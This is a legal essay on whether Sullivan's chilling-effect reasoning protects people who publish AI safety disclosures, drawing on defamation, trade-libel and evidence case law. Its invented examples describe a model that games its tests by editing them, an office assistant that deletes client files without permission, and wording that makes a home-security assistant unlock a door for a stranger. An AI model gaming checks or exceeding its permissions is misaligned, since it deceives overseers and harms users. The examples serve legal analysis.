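# Chilling effects of liability on AI safety disclosures: does the reasoning of New York Times v. Sullivan apply?

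## The Sullivan decision and the kinds of AI safety disclosure

A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful and useful speech because they fear its legal consequences. The best-known American explanation of this effect comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama official had won a large sum from the newspaper over an advertisement with several mistakes, and the Court reversed the judgment. It reasoned that people who argue about public affairs will inevitably get some facts wrong, and that if they must pay for every honest mistake, they will hold back true statements as well.

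A similar worry now arises over artificial intelligence. AI developers and outside researchers publish accounts of how AI systems failed. Any such publication or report of a failure, risk or incident is a safety disclosure. Engineers, regulators and users can learn from a disclosure, but whoever makes it can be sued. If fear of a lawsuit deters people from making accurate disclosures, the loss looks much like the one that troubled the justices in 1964. But Sullivan concerned criticism of government, a plaintiff who held public office, and a complaint that the criticism was false, and many AI disclosures differ on all three points.

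### The advertisement and the verdict

On 29 March 1960 the New York Times ran a full-page advertisement titled "Heed Their Rising Voices". A committee supporting Martin Luther King Jr. had bought the page for about $4,800 to raise money for the student civil rights movement, for voting rights and for King's defence against a perjury charge. Passages in two of the advertisement's ten paragraphs led to the suit. They described how the authorities had treated student protesters in Montgomery, Alabama, and how "Southern violators" had treated King.

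L. B. Sullivan, one of Montgomery's three elected commissioners, supervised the city's police. The advertisement did not name him, but he sued for libel, arguing that readers would take "police", and the "they" who had arrested King, to mean him. Libel is written defamation. *Supreme Court Nominee Elena Kagan* (Liu, 2010), a paper for the US Congress, defines defamation as the publication of a false statement of fact that injures another person's reputation.

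Parts of the text were wrong. The students on the steps of the state capitol had sung the national anthem, not "My Country, 'Tis of Thee". The state had expelled nine students for demanding service at a courthouse lunch counter on another day, not for leading the demonstration. Police had gone near the campus in large numbers on three occasions but had never surrounded it. Nobody had padlocked the dining hall to starve the students out. Police had arrested King four times, not seven.

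The trial judge told the jury that the words were libellous in themselves, so Alabama law presumed falsity, malice and damage, and a publisher could avoid liability only by proving the facts true in every detail. Sullivan did not try to show that he had lost money, and only about 394 of the roughly 650,000 copies of that day's paper had circulated in Alabama. The jury still awarded him the full $500,000 he had asked for, against the Times and four Black clergymen who testified that they had never authorised the use of their names. The Supreme Court noted that the sum was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel statute.

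The Times told the justices that it faced four other suits over the same advertisement, one of which had already produced a second $500,000 verdict. Justice Hugo Black, in a separate opinion, counted eleven pending suits by Alabama officials against the Times, for $5.6 million, and five against the broadcaster CBS, for $1.7 million. Barbas (2025), in *The Enduring Significance of New York Times v. Sullivan*, counts seventeen suits that southern officials had brought against northern media by 1964, seeking more than $288 million. That total is a poor guide to the size of a typical claim, because the head of the Mississippi Highway Patrol alone asked for $276 million. The Times's response is better evidence of a chilling effect. Its lawyers ordered all staff to stay out of Alabama, so the paper had no reporter in one of the main places of the civil rights struggle, and readers lost whatever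 reporting, accurate or not, would have come from there.

### What the Court held

All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice William Brennan's opinion for the Supreme Court set out what may be called the Sullivan rule, under which a public official cannot win damages for a defamatory falsehood about official conduct without proving actual malice. Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require ill will. The official must prove it with "convincing clarity", a higher standard than civil cases ordinarily require. Hugo Black, William Douglas and Arthur Goldberg would have given critics of official conduct an unconditional privilege. Black thought the malice requirement would not protect anyone reliably, because malice is "hard to prove and hard to disprove".

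The evidence showed at most that the Times had been negligent, meaning that it had failed to take the care a reasonable person would take. Nobody checked the advertisement against stories in the paper's own files that would have exposed errors in it. The advertising staff had relied on the good reputation of the listed sponsors and on a letter from the committee's chairman, A. Philip Randolph. Barbas argues that Brennan chose the more protective standard partly because a negligence test, the usual one in personal injury suits, would not have saved a newspaper that admitted its carelessness. The choice matters for AI disclosures because an injured person is also likely to accuse a developer of negligence.

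Two less famous parts of the judgment also matter here. Alabama's courts had held that the First Amendment did not apply to a suit between private parties. Brennan answered that a court enforcing a state's libel law is exercising state power, even in a private suit. He also held that stories in a newspaper's files do not show that the newspaper "knew" a statement was false, because the people responsible for publishing the statement must themselves have known. *Six important First Amendment rulings in New York Times v. Sullivan*, a media lawyer's guide to the case, says this ruling spares publishers a good deal of discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side can compel the other to hand over documents. Discovery costs money even for a defendant who wins, and it can turn up material for further claims.

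### Four premises

The case for the rule rests on four premises, and each can hold or fail without the others:

1. Honest error cannot be avoided.
2. Fear of damages deters true speech as well as false.
3. The public loses more from silence than the injured person gains from compensation.
4. The person under criticism has a public role and means of reply.

Brennan wrote that "erroneous statement is inevitable in free debate" and that free expression needs "breathing space" to survive. The Times is an awkward illustration, because it could have caught some of the mistakes by searching its own files. The premise makes more sense as a claim about publishing in bulk, because even conscientious editors will miss some errors across thousands of statements. Ten years later, in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court said that false statements of fact have no constitutional value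 of their own, but that the law protects some of them in order to protect the speech that matters.

The argument about deterrence depends on what a speaker must be able to prove. Suppose a critic correctly believes that an official has done something wrong. If the official sues and the critic must prove every detail, a missing document or a reluctant witness may be enough to lose the case. Even a successful defence is expensive. The critic may therefore keep quiet, or say something much milder, in Brennan's words "because of doubt whether it can be proved in court". Brennan drew on an earlier case about a bookseller. A shopkeeper who is criminally liable for obscene books he has not read will stock only books he has read, and his customers will lose lawful books along with the unlawful ones.

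The sums in Sullivan illustrate the incentive to reject true speech. The Times took about $4,800 for the page, while a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $500,000 verdict costs $5,000 on average, before legal fees. A publisher doing that calculation would turn the advertisement down even if almost all of it were true. But this is reasoning from incentives, and Brennan did not count the stories that editors had withheld. How much true speech a given threat of liability suppresses is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between trades.

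The balance between public loss and private gain is the least well supported of the four. Brennan quoted a 1908 Kansas decision whose judges thought the benefit of discussing candidates for office was so great, and the chance of injury to private character so small, that injured people must sometimes go without a remedy. Neither court tried to measure the benefit or the injury. Sullivan was an easy plaintiff to reject because he had shown no loss, and Black suspected that the affair had raised Sullivan's standing in Montgomery.

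John Goldmark, a legislator in Washington State, was a harder case. He lost his seat largely because of a false campaign linking him to the Communist Party. He won a libel judgment but lost it within months because the new rule required proof of actual malice. Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a justice, described his treatment in a 1993 essay that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kagan's Views on New York Times v. Sullivan, as of 1993* reproduces at length. Kagan thought Sullivan was rightly decided, but she doubted that unpunished falsehood always serves the public, since the lies about Goldmark more likely corrupted the debate than enriched it. In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court conceded that "many deserving plaintiffs" would fail under the rule, including some whose defamers had meant to hurt them.

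On the target's public role, Brennan held that elected commissioners should be able to bear criticism as judges must. Officials already had protection when citizens sued them over statements made in office, and he thought their critics deserved a fair equivalent. Only Goldberg's separate opinion discussed the target's means of reply. The Court took up that point in *Gertz* to explain why a private individual need not meet the Sullivan standard. It reasoned that public officials and public figures can usually answer a false charge and have accepted closer scrutiny by entering public life. The Court gave the second reason more weight and admitted in a footnote that a rebuttal seldom undoes the harm.

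Liu reports that Kagan similarly read Sullivan as depending on what the speech was about and on the balance of power between critic and target. A graduate student who criticises a large AI developer is in much the same position as the critics in Sullivan, but a developer facing a customer injured by its product is not.

### Three disclosures and the lawsuits they invite

A safety disclosure can lead to legal claims other than defamation. Under product liability law, the maker or seller of a defective product must pay for injuries the defect causes, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Laws against consumer deception forbid businesses to mislead buyers about things that matter to their choices. Regulators enforce these laws, and in many states buyers can also sue under them. Three invented examples show how these claims affect disclosure in different ways.

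Suppose a university group tests a chatbot that a company sells to pharmacies. The group reports that the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in 12 of 200 conversations, but the group misread three answers and the correct figure is nine. The company loses orders and sues for defamation. This dispute over an outside researcher's report of a failure in a company's system closely resembles Sullivan, because the report contains an honest error, its substance is true, and the company is well able to publish a correction. The company might also claim that the group broke the chatbot's terms of use by testing it, and that claim would not depend on whether the report was accurate.

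Suppose a developer publishes an incident report, an account of an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside its instructions. The developer's AI office assistant deleted files at forty client firms before the company's engineers noticed. One of the firms sues for negligence, uses the report as evidence, and asks in discovery for the internal messages and test results behind it. Another sues for consumer deception because the company had advertised that the assistant never deletes anything without permission. Both firms need the report to be true, so neither accuses the developer of lying in it.

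Requiring proof of actual malice would not protect this developer, because its report contains no false statement. The fear of publishing could be just as strong, perhaps stronger, since an accurate and detailed report helps the plaintiffs most. But these plaintiffs have a better claim than Sullivan had. They suffered an actual loss and hold no public office, and without the report they might never have learned why their files disappeared.

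In the last example, a researcher or the developer itself publishes the exact wording that makes a home-security assistant unlock the door for a stranger. A burglar uses it, and the householder sues whoever published it for negligence, arguing that a careful person would have waited for a repair or left the wording out. This is third-party harm, meaning harm to someone other than the discloser and the developer. The finding was correct, and it helped the burglar for the same reason it helped the engineers who had to fix the lock.

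| Disclosure | Who might sue | For what | Is the complaint that the disclosure was false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside researcher reports a failure in someone else's system | The developer | Defamation; breach of terms of use | Yes for defamation; no for breach of terms |
| A developer reports its own failure | People whom the failure harmed; customers who relied on earlier claims | Negligence or product liability; consumer deception | Usually no; the plaintiffs rely on the report, though they may call earlier advertising false |
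| Either publishes a finding that a reader could misuse | The victim of the reader's act | Negligence | No; an accurate finding did the damage |

A developer's report can also be false. If the company had written that four firms lost files when it knew the number was forty, customers who relied on the lower figure might sue over the report itself. The prospect of a suit over a misleading disclosure gives a developer reason to be accurate as well as reason to be silent.

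### The rule and the rationale

The Sullivan rule is a constitutional rule that applies only to defamation suits by public officials and, since a 1967 decision, by public figures, who are people prominent in public life or in a particular controversy. Of the three invented disputes, it could help only the university group, and only if a court treated the chatbot's maker as a public figure.

The rationale for the Sullivan rule is that error is inevitable in debate, that fear of damages deters true speech as well as false, and that the public bears the loss. This reasoning is not limited to libel. A legislature could accept it and protect incident reports that the Constitution does not. The rule can also apply where parts of its rationale do not. In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that a broad rule will often govern cases in which some of the reasons for it are missing. Kagan made this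 complaint about courts applying actual malice to celebrity gossip.

The distinction would still matter if the Court overruled Sullivan, because legislators could adopt the decision's reasoning as policy. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have criticised the decision, though Quinn, in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*, reported in June 2026 that no other justice had shown interest in reconsidering it. Legislators could not copy the actual malice test for a developer that reports its own failure, because the test separates honest mistakes from lies, and the firm that lost its files is suing over the deletion rather than a false statement.

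## Court decisions on outsiders who criticise a company's product

The Sullivan rule protected a newspaper that had criticised an elected official. Later decisions mostly determine how far that protection extends to people who criticise a company's product, and an invented case helps to show what each decision adds. A small non-profit evaluator gives a named AI model 1,000 coding tasks and reports that the model cheated in 50% of them by editing the tests that check its work. Because of a coding error, the evaluator's script flags every run in which a test file changed, even though the testing software, not the model, changed the file in most of those runs. The model cheated in only 50 runs, or 5%. Customers cancel their contracts, and the developer sues.

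The developer can sue for defamation, which concerns the company's own reputation, or for trade libel (also called product disparagement), which concerns the reputation of what it sells. In *Pacira Biosciences, Inc. v. American Society of Anesthesiologists, Inc.* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit explained that a trade libel plaintiff in New Jersey must also prove malice and a financial loss, and that critics have the same privileges against both claims. It is less certain that the Constitution requires actual malice in product cases. In *'Actual malice' and product disparagement*, Tannenbaum (2003) reported that most courts assumed it does, though the Supreme Court had never ruled on the point.

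### Fact or opinion

Calling a criticism an opinion would not by itself protect the evaluator from a lawsuit. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a columnist had implied that a school wrestling coach lied under oath, and the newspaper defended the column as opinion. The Supreme Court refused to create a separate exemption for opinion. It protected statements on public matters that cannot be proved false, but said that writing "in my opinion" before calling someone a liar changes nothing. The evaluator's 50% comes from a count of runs, so calling it an opinion would not help. "This model is too unreliable to work unsupervised" is a judgment, but it could still lose its protection if the facts stated to support it are wrong.

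Scientific conclusions are harder to classify because an experiment can in principle refute them, yet experts may disagree about them for years. Judge Lynch (2013) addressed this problem for the federal appeals court in New York in *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* ONY and a competitor, Chiesi, sold surfactants, which keep the lungs of premature babies from collapsing. Chiesi paid for a database of patients, and doctors who had consulted for Chiesi used it to write a journal article reporting a 49.6% greater likelihood of death with ONY's product. ONY complained that the doctors had deliberately left out figures on how long the babies stayed in hospital, which it said would have shown that Chiesi's patients were healthier to begin with.

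ONY lost before discovery. Lynch treated the article's conclusions much like opinion because the authors had drawn them from data that nobody called fraudulent, had described the data and methods accurately, and had written on a subject of real scientific disagreement. Other specialists could then assess the inference, which judges are poorly equipped to do. The journal had printed letters from ONY's officers along with the authors' answers. Lynch also rejected the claim over Chiesi's promotional material because ONY did not allege that the material misstated the article.

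This protection differs usefully from the Sullivan rule in that a scientist who meets its conditions need not prove good faith about the inference. ONY lost even though it had alleged a deliberate omission by the authors. The Digital Media Law Project's *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* welcomed the result but criticised the test, arguing that distinctions based on the merits of the science complicate the already unclear line between fact and opinion.

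*Pacira* concerned a painkiller called Exparel, which brought in nearly all of its maker's revenue. In February 2021 the journal *Anesthesiology* announced on its cover that the drug was "not superior" to standard local anaesthetics. It printed two reviews of the evidence and an editorial, and the society behind the journal repeated the conclusions in a podcast and a training course. The company said that the authors had picked unfavourable studies and pooled results improperly. The Third Circuit replied that the legal question was whether a court could verify the statement, and that the company's objections concerned the reliability of the research. The court reasoned that "not superior" was loose language, that the authors had listed the limitations of their work, and that the readers were specialists who could see the data and methods.

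The same judges declined to say that everything in a scientific journal is immune. They noted that a plaintiff may be able to sue over fabricated data, and that another appeals court had suggested a scientific statement may become verifiable once experts agree on the answer. *Third Circuit follows Second in protecting medical journals against trade libel claims* (2023) observes that courts treat scientific claims as opinion when the speaker addresses experts and discloses the details, but as fact in ordinary consumer advertising. An AI company that promotes its own model with a flawed test of a competitor's model would therefore have a weaker defence than a university group.

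*We need federal anti-SLAPP law* (2026) describes a more recent ruling in which a scientist defeated defamation claims over the sweetener Splenda. The court relied on the language of *ONY* and extended its reasoning beyond journals, holding that accurate descriptions of a study cannot support a libel claim, whether they appear in an article or a podcast.

These cases would probably protect the AI evaluator's choice of tasks, definition of cheating and conclusion that the model is unsafe. They are much less likely to protect the 50% figure. The evaluator reported counting runs in which the model edited a test, but the script counted something else, so the description of the method is wrong even though nobody committed fraud. Publishing the script and the transcripts would improve the evaluator's position because readers could then find the mistake themselves. Lynch's argument for leaving scientific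 disputes to scientists depends on scientists being able to find such mistakes.

Accusing a person of misconduct is riskier than criticising a product, but similar reasoning can apply. Three business school professors who write the blog Data Colada examined papers by Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School and concluded that someone had tampered with the data. Gino denied it and sued Harvard and the bloggers for $25 million. The ACLU urged the court to protect opinions when the speaker shares the underlying facts (*Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, 2023). Judge Myong Joun dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024, while a contract claim against Harvard survived (Byrne, 2024, *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada*). Joun called the material the bloggers sent to Harvard their "subjective interpretation of the facts available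 to them", according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Court Clears Researchers of Defamation for Identifying Manipulated Data*. He also treated Gino as a public figure who had not plausibly alleged actual malice.

Courts elsewhere may protect critics less. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Grossman, Rivkin and Bailen (2019) argued to the Supreme Court that the highest local court in Washington, DC, had limited protection for subjective commentary to things like book reviews. They represented one side in a case about accusations against the climate scientist Michael Mann, so they were arguing for a client when they described a split among the courts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

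### Who must prove what

If the 50% is a statement of fact, the next issue is whether it is false. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court required the plaintiff to prove falsity when a media defendant has spoken on a matter of public concern, whereas Alabama's courts in Sullivan's case had required the defendant to prove truth. The Court did not decide whether the same rule protects defendants outside the media, a group that includes most AI researchers. The media lawyer Lee Levine, writing in Collins's *The uninhibited Sullivan debate continues*, argues that most of the justices had already rejected the distinction between media and non-media defendants in another case.

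Requiring the developer to prove the statement false would not protect this evaluator, because the developer can rerun the tasks or check the logs. That requirement helps more when the facts are hard to recover, such as when the developer has since changed the model. Small errors matter less, since courts ask whether a statement is substantially true. A reported rate of 6% would probably meet that test if the true rate was 5%, but a reported rate ten times the true one would not.

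How much fault the developer must prove depends on whether it is a public figure. The Supreme Court extended the Sullivan rule to public figures in *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* (1967). In *Gertz*, it added that some plaintiffs are public figures only for a controversy they have joined. A private plaintiff must still prove some fault, usually negligence.

A large developer that advertises the safety of its models and lobbies on AI law would probably count as a public figure in a dispute over a safety test, but a start-up with one little-known model might not. Someone who is well known in one area is not always a public figure in another. Hinckley Allen's *When Celebrity Doctors Aren't Celebrities* describes a court's ruling that a doctor who often discussed alternative wellness in the media was not a public figure for statements about a different subject. Deciding whether a plaintiff is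 a public figure can also be slow. In October 2019, in a doctor's suit over articles about a veterans' hospital, the US District Court for the District of Maine ordered a first phase of discovery limited to whether the doctor was a public official or public figure. The defendants filed their motion on that question in December 2020.

Courts separately consider whether a statement involves a matter of public concern. If it does, *Gertz* forbids punitive damages, and damages without proof of actual loss, unless the plaintiff proves actual malice. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a building firm was bankrupt. The Supreme Court allowed both kinds of damages without proof of actual malice. The main opinion stressed that the report was confidential and served only the subscribers' business interests.

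A published safety test of a widely used model is almost certainly a matter of public concern. A confidential report that an evaluator sells to five corporate clients looks more like the credit report, and an honest mistake in it could lead to higher damages. This could discourage evaluators from checking a finding privately before announcing it.

### Bose and the honest mistake

If the developer is a public figure, it must prove that the evaluator published the 50% figure with actual malice. The closest precedent is *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984), which concerned a magazine's review of a loudspeaker.

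In May 1970 *Consumer Reports*, the magazine of the non-profit Consumers Union, reviewed the Bose 901, a loudspeaker that reflected eight-ninths of its sound off the wall behind it. According to the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S., Inc.* (1982), engineers compared the 901 with another speaker by playing first a cricket-like noise that moved from left to right and then various stereo recordings. The review said that when music was played through the Bose, instruments seemed to grow to gigantic size and "tended to wander about the room". The "panel" of listeners was two employees, who both later testified that the sound had stayed within a few feet of the wall.

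After a 19-day trial without a jury, the judge rejected most of Bose's complaints. Remarks about sound quality were opinion, and Bose had not disproved what the review said about instruments seeming gigantic or about the power the speakers needed. Calling two people a panel was misleading but did not disparage the product. The judge found only the phrase "about the room" both false and damaging. Larry Seligson, the engineer who wrote it, testified that he had meant "along the wall". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.*, the judge found this "impossible to believe". He concluded that such an articulate man must have known the phrase was wrong. Bose won $115,296 in damages and $95,609.64 in interest and costs.

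In its *Brief for Respondents*, Consumers Union objected that the trial judge had inferred malice from the error alone, on the theory that a responsible publisher with intelligent staff cannot make an honest mistake. That theory should worry AI evaluators, whose authority comes from technical skill, because a court that followed it could reason that skilled programmers must have known their script was broken.

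The First Circuit reversed, and the US Supreme Court upheld the reversal by six votes to three in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Seligson's attempt to explain away the phrase did not prove he had realised it was inaccurate when he published it. Proof that a statement is false is not proof of actual malice. Stevens also held that appeal judges must examine the evidence of actual malice independently, even though they normally defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, so an evaluator who loses in a hostile local court can have the decisive issue reviewed again on appeal.

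The victory took 14 years. *The Untold Story Behind the Bose CU Case* (Lander, 1984) reports that Bose hired a private detective who posed as a manufacturer's representative and paid Seligson and a former colleague $2,000 to develop a speaker they had patented. The company hoped to show that Seligson had a commercial motive, but the judge rejected the argument. In 1974 another magazine criticised the 901, and after a ten-page letter from Bose's lawyer it printed an article the company had prepared. The legal threat did change what the magazine published, although readers gained a second view without losing the first.

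Bose also had a fair complaint about method. Soon after the review appeared, company executives visited Consumers Union and asked the staff to repeat the demonstration, but the staff refused. According to the US Supreme Court's transcript of the argument, Bose's lawyer told the justices that Seligson had promised to identify the recordings but never did. Without them, the company could not show its dealers and customers that the instruments did not seem to move. The developer of a misreported AI model is in the same position if the evaluator will not release its tasks or transcripts. The Court in *Gertz* assumed that public figures can answer a false charge, but that is hard to do well without the evidence.

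The evaluator would not lose the case for carelessness alone. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court defined recklessness as publishing despite serious doubts about the truth, and held that failing to investigate is not enough. *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989) added that a publisher who deliberately avoids learning the truth can also be reckless. The newspaper in that case had neither interviewed a key witness nor listened to a tape that might have contradicted its story.

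In the invented case, the script flagged 500 runs, 450 of them innocent. A random sample of ten flagged transcripts would contain, on average, one case of cheating and nine false alarms, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the evaluator checked the transcripts.

| Before publication, the evaluator ... | If the developer is a public figure | If the developer is a private figure |
|---|---|---|
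| checked the script against a sensible sample of runs that happened not to reveal the error | The evaluator should win | The evaluator should probably win, because it took reasonable care |
| read none of the flagged transcripts | The evaluator should probably win, since negligence is not actual malice | The developer can probably recover losses it proves |
| read ten, saw that nine were innocent, and published 50% anyway | The developer has strong evidence of actual malice | The developer should win and can seek punitive damages |
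| heard from the developer about the error and refused to open the logs | The developer can argue deliberate avoidance of the truth | The developer should probably win |

Courts judge the speaker's state of mind at the time of publication. If the evaluator discovered the error a week later, that would not make the original report malicious, but repeating the 50% figure in a conference talk would be a new and knowing falsehood.

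A critic can also lose protection by designing a test to make a product fail. Suzuki sued Consumers Union over a 1988 rating of its Samurai vehicle as unacceptable for tipping too easily. The testers had changed the course after the Samurai completed the usual one without tipping. In 2003 a federal appeals court sent the case towards trial because a jury could find that they had set out to make the vehicle tip. The parties settled before a jury decided the question. An AI evaluator who keeps rewriting prompts until a model misbehaves does something similar. There are good reasons to do this, since safety testing normally includes a search for rare failures, but it is dangerous to present the result as the model's ordinary failure rate.

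### Claims that do not depend on falsehood

A developer might try to avoid the actual malice requirement by suing for something other than defamation. The Supreme Court limited this option in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). A jury had found that nobody could take a crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The justices unanimously held that a public figure who brings that claim over a publication must also prove that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. In *ONY*, Lynch likewise rejected claims for false advertising, deceptive business practices and interference with trade on a single line of reasoning.

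The Supreme Court extended its concern about chilled speech to other kinds of cases, though it applied different legal tests. *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) overturned a multimillion-dollar award against church members who had picketed a marine's funeral. The majority relied on the public importance of the picketers' subject and did not apply the actual malice test. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man convicted over messages he sent to a singer. Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, drew on defamation law to require proof that a speaker was at least reckless about whether others would take the words as threats. Otherwise, she reasoned, people would hold back lawful speech for fear of misjudging its effect.

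*Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991) limits the First Amendment's protection of true statements. Dan Cohen, who worked for a political campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters damaging records about an opposing candidate after they promised Cohen anonymity. Two newspapers named him anyway, and he lost his job. Although what they printed was true, the Supreme Court held five to four that the First Amendment did not prevent Cohen from recovering damages for the broken promise. A law that makes everyone keep certain promises applies to newspapers too, even if it makes reporting more expensive.

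An AI developer that sues over a confidentiality agreement, terms of use or unauthorised computer access can make the same argument, but the amount at stake may be limited. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), reporters took jobs in a supermarket chain under false pretences and filmed unsanitary food handling. A federal appeals court let the chain recover two dollars, one for trespass and one for disloyalty as employees. It refused damages for the effects of the broadcast because the chain was trying to recover for harm to its reputation without proving what a defamation plaintiff must prove. An AI developer might likewise win its contract claim and recover nothing for the customers it lost.

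### Ending a suit early

Winning after years of discovery does little to protect a small research group with little money for lawyers. *Defamation Claims Arising from Research Misconduct Cases* (2025) reports that researchers accused of misconduct have sued or threatened to sue critics of their data to silence them. Most American states have passed laws against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which are weak claims meant to burden a critic. These laws vary, but a typical one lets the defendant ask for an early ruling, pauses most discovery in the meantime, and makes a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees.

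New York's legislature has extended the Sullivan standard beyond what the Constitution requires. In suits over speech on matters of public interest, plaintiffs must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, even if they are not public figures. This would help an AI evaluator sued there by an obscure start-up.

There is no federal anti-SLAPP law, and federal judges disagree about how much of a state's anti-SLAPP law applies in federal court. Oetken (2024), in *Bobulinski v. Tarlov*, dismissed a defamation suit against a television commentator and described New York's fee provision as mandatory. In Massachusetts, however, the judge refused to make Gino pay the Data Colada researchers' legal expenses, as Byrne (2025) reported in *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*. Supporters had given more than $378,000 towards the researchers' defence. The Splenda scientist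 won on summary judgment, which avoids a trial but usually comes after discovery.

In England and Wales, section 6 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a privilege to a statement in a scientific or academic journal if it concerns a scientific or academic matter and if the editor and at least one other expert independently reviewed its merit before publication. Fair and accurate summaries of such statements are also privileged. A claimant can defeat the privilege by showing malice, which in English law usually means that the speaker did not honestly believe the statement or acted mainly from an improper motive.

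The two approaches would treat the 50% error differently. If two reviewers had missed the bug and a journal had printed the figure, section 6 would protect an honest author, but *ONY* might not, because the description of the method was inaccurate. If the evaluator had posted the same report on its own website with all its code, section 6 would not apply and the reasoning in *ONY* would be more relevant. Many AI evaluations first appear as web reports or preprints, so their authors in England would need another defence, such as proving that the statement was substantially true, or that it was on a matter of public interest and they reasonably believed that publishing it served that interest.

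### The dispute over overruling Sullivan

Much of the protection for American evaluators depends on Sullivan, which two justices want to revisit. Holloway (2026), in *The Case Against New York Times v. Sullivan*, argues that the founders regarded libel as an abuse outside the freedom of the press, so the Court had no authority to invent a special rule for public officials. Holloway adds that voters need true information about people in public life, and that the rule lets publishers mislead voters without consequence. Justice Clarence Thomas has similarly called Sullivan and its successors policy decisions presented as constitutional law.

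The legal historian G. Edward White would keep the *Sullivan* rule for public officials but overrule *Butts* and the part of *Gertz* that applied it to public figures. Critics of AI developers would then lose the rule's protection, because developers are companies, not officials. White argues that the public figure cases departed from the rule's purpose of protecting criticism of government, and that injured people now find it very hard to win defamation suits.

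Levine denies both points in his reply, which Collins published. He reads Sullivan as protecting discussion of public affairs generally, because citizens need information to govern themselves. On the difficulty of winning, he notes that defamation trials have become rarer at about the same rate as other civil trials, while settlements have become larger and more frequent. He lists plaintiffs who have obtained large sums from media companies despite the rule, including the voting machine company Dominion. This evidence counters the claim that public figures cannot win, but it is less informative about plaintiffs with good cases and little money.

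Barbas, in *New York Times v. Sullivan: Perspectives from History*, defends the decision by describing the law it replaced. While the original case was on appeal, Alabama officials seized and sold property belonging to the four ministers, including Ralph Abernathy's five-year-old Buick. The New York office of Martin Luther King's organisation spent $27,000 on the libel cases in 1961, nearly a tenth of its budget. The courts were unusually hostile, so the episode is weak evidence of how judges would treat an AI company's suit today, but it does show how much a libel suit can cost a small organisation before any appeal court rules.

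The Supreme Court has shown little interest in reconsidering *Sullivan*. The Media Law Resource Center's *Libel Developments* (2023) records the view that *Counterman* had ended any prospect of the Court doing so, since most of the justices had just relied on *Sullivan*'s reasoning. In March 2025 the Court declined to hear a petition from the casino owner Steve Wynn, who had asked it directly to overrule *Sullivan*, and in June 2026 it declined to hear one from Alan Dershowitz.

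If the Supreme Court overruled *Sullivan*, some protections would remain, because *Milkovich* and *ONY* concern what counts as a statement of fact and New York's actual malice requirement comes from a state statute. In a state without such a statute, a return to the older common law would mean liability without fault and presumed damages. An evaluator that had taken reasonable care to check its script could then owe the developer damages for an error it had no reason to suspect.

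## Court decisions on companies that report their own failures

The actual malice test gives little protection to a developer that accurately reports its own failure, because the people who sue it usually accept the report as true and use it as evidence.

Suppose the invented office assistant deleted files at forty client firms in March. In April the developer publishes an incident report explaining that its engineers had seen two such deletions in tests in January, and that the assistant had treated the request "clean up this folder" as permission to delete. The developer has since added a confirmation step, and it advises clients to keep backups. The new step reaches some clients late, and in May the assistant deletes files at a forty-first firm. That firm and one of the March clients sue, alleging negligence and defective design. Assume that their contracts allow these claims and that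 the court treats the software as a product, though whether software counts as one is still disputed.

### How plaintiffs use a safety report

The hearsay rule usually prevents a party from using a statement made outside court to prove a fact. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) allows a party to use its opponent's own statements this way, including what the opponent's employees said about their work. The March client can therefore show the jury the developer's explanation of the cause without calling an engineer, even if the explanation does not admit fault. A client suing for consumer deception can use the same explanation to prove that the developer's advertising, which promised no deletions without permission, was untrue.

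The developer cannot use this rule to offer the report in its own favour. It can ask the judge to admit other passages that the jury needs for a fair reading, or argue that the report is an ordinary business record. The business record argument failed in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), where a railway offered an engine driver's account of a crossing accident, which he gave to company officials two days later. The Supreme Court reasoned that such accounts were mainly useful for litigation, not for running a railway. A developer that reviews every incident as part of its engineering work would have a stronger argument.

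A negligence plaintiff must also show that the developer knew, or should have known, of the danger. The January tests show this for the March client, and the April report shows it for the May client. Marshall Dennehey's *Blumer v. Ford Motor, 2011 Pa. Super. 99* summarises a Pennsylvania parking brake case in which the court admitted reports of earlier failures in vehicles with the same brake design but excluded reports of failures with other causes. Even an unconfirmed complaint can matter. In a golf car case before the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, the plaintiffs argued that evidence of an earlier accident was not hearsay because they offered it only to show that the manufacturer had notice.

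Courts limit evidence of other incidents. According to LexPlug's *Cameron v. Otto Bock Orthopedic Industry, Inc*, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of reports of other product failures because the plaintiffs had not shown that the circumstances were substantially similar, and because the information came from patients. Similarity will be hard to judge for AI systems. For example, the same model may delete files after two quite different requests, and engineers may not know whether the cause was the same.

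A defendant is ordinarily responsible only for the kinds of harm a reasonable person could have anticipated, so evidence that a developer knew of a danger also helps show that the harm was foreseeable. A developer that listed unwanted deletions in a published risk assessment would struggle to call the March losses unforeseeable. A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes is much weaker evidence. Developers that study their own systems most closely will therefore tend to produce the most useful evidence against themselves.

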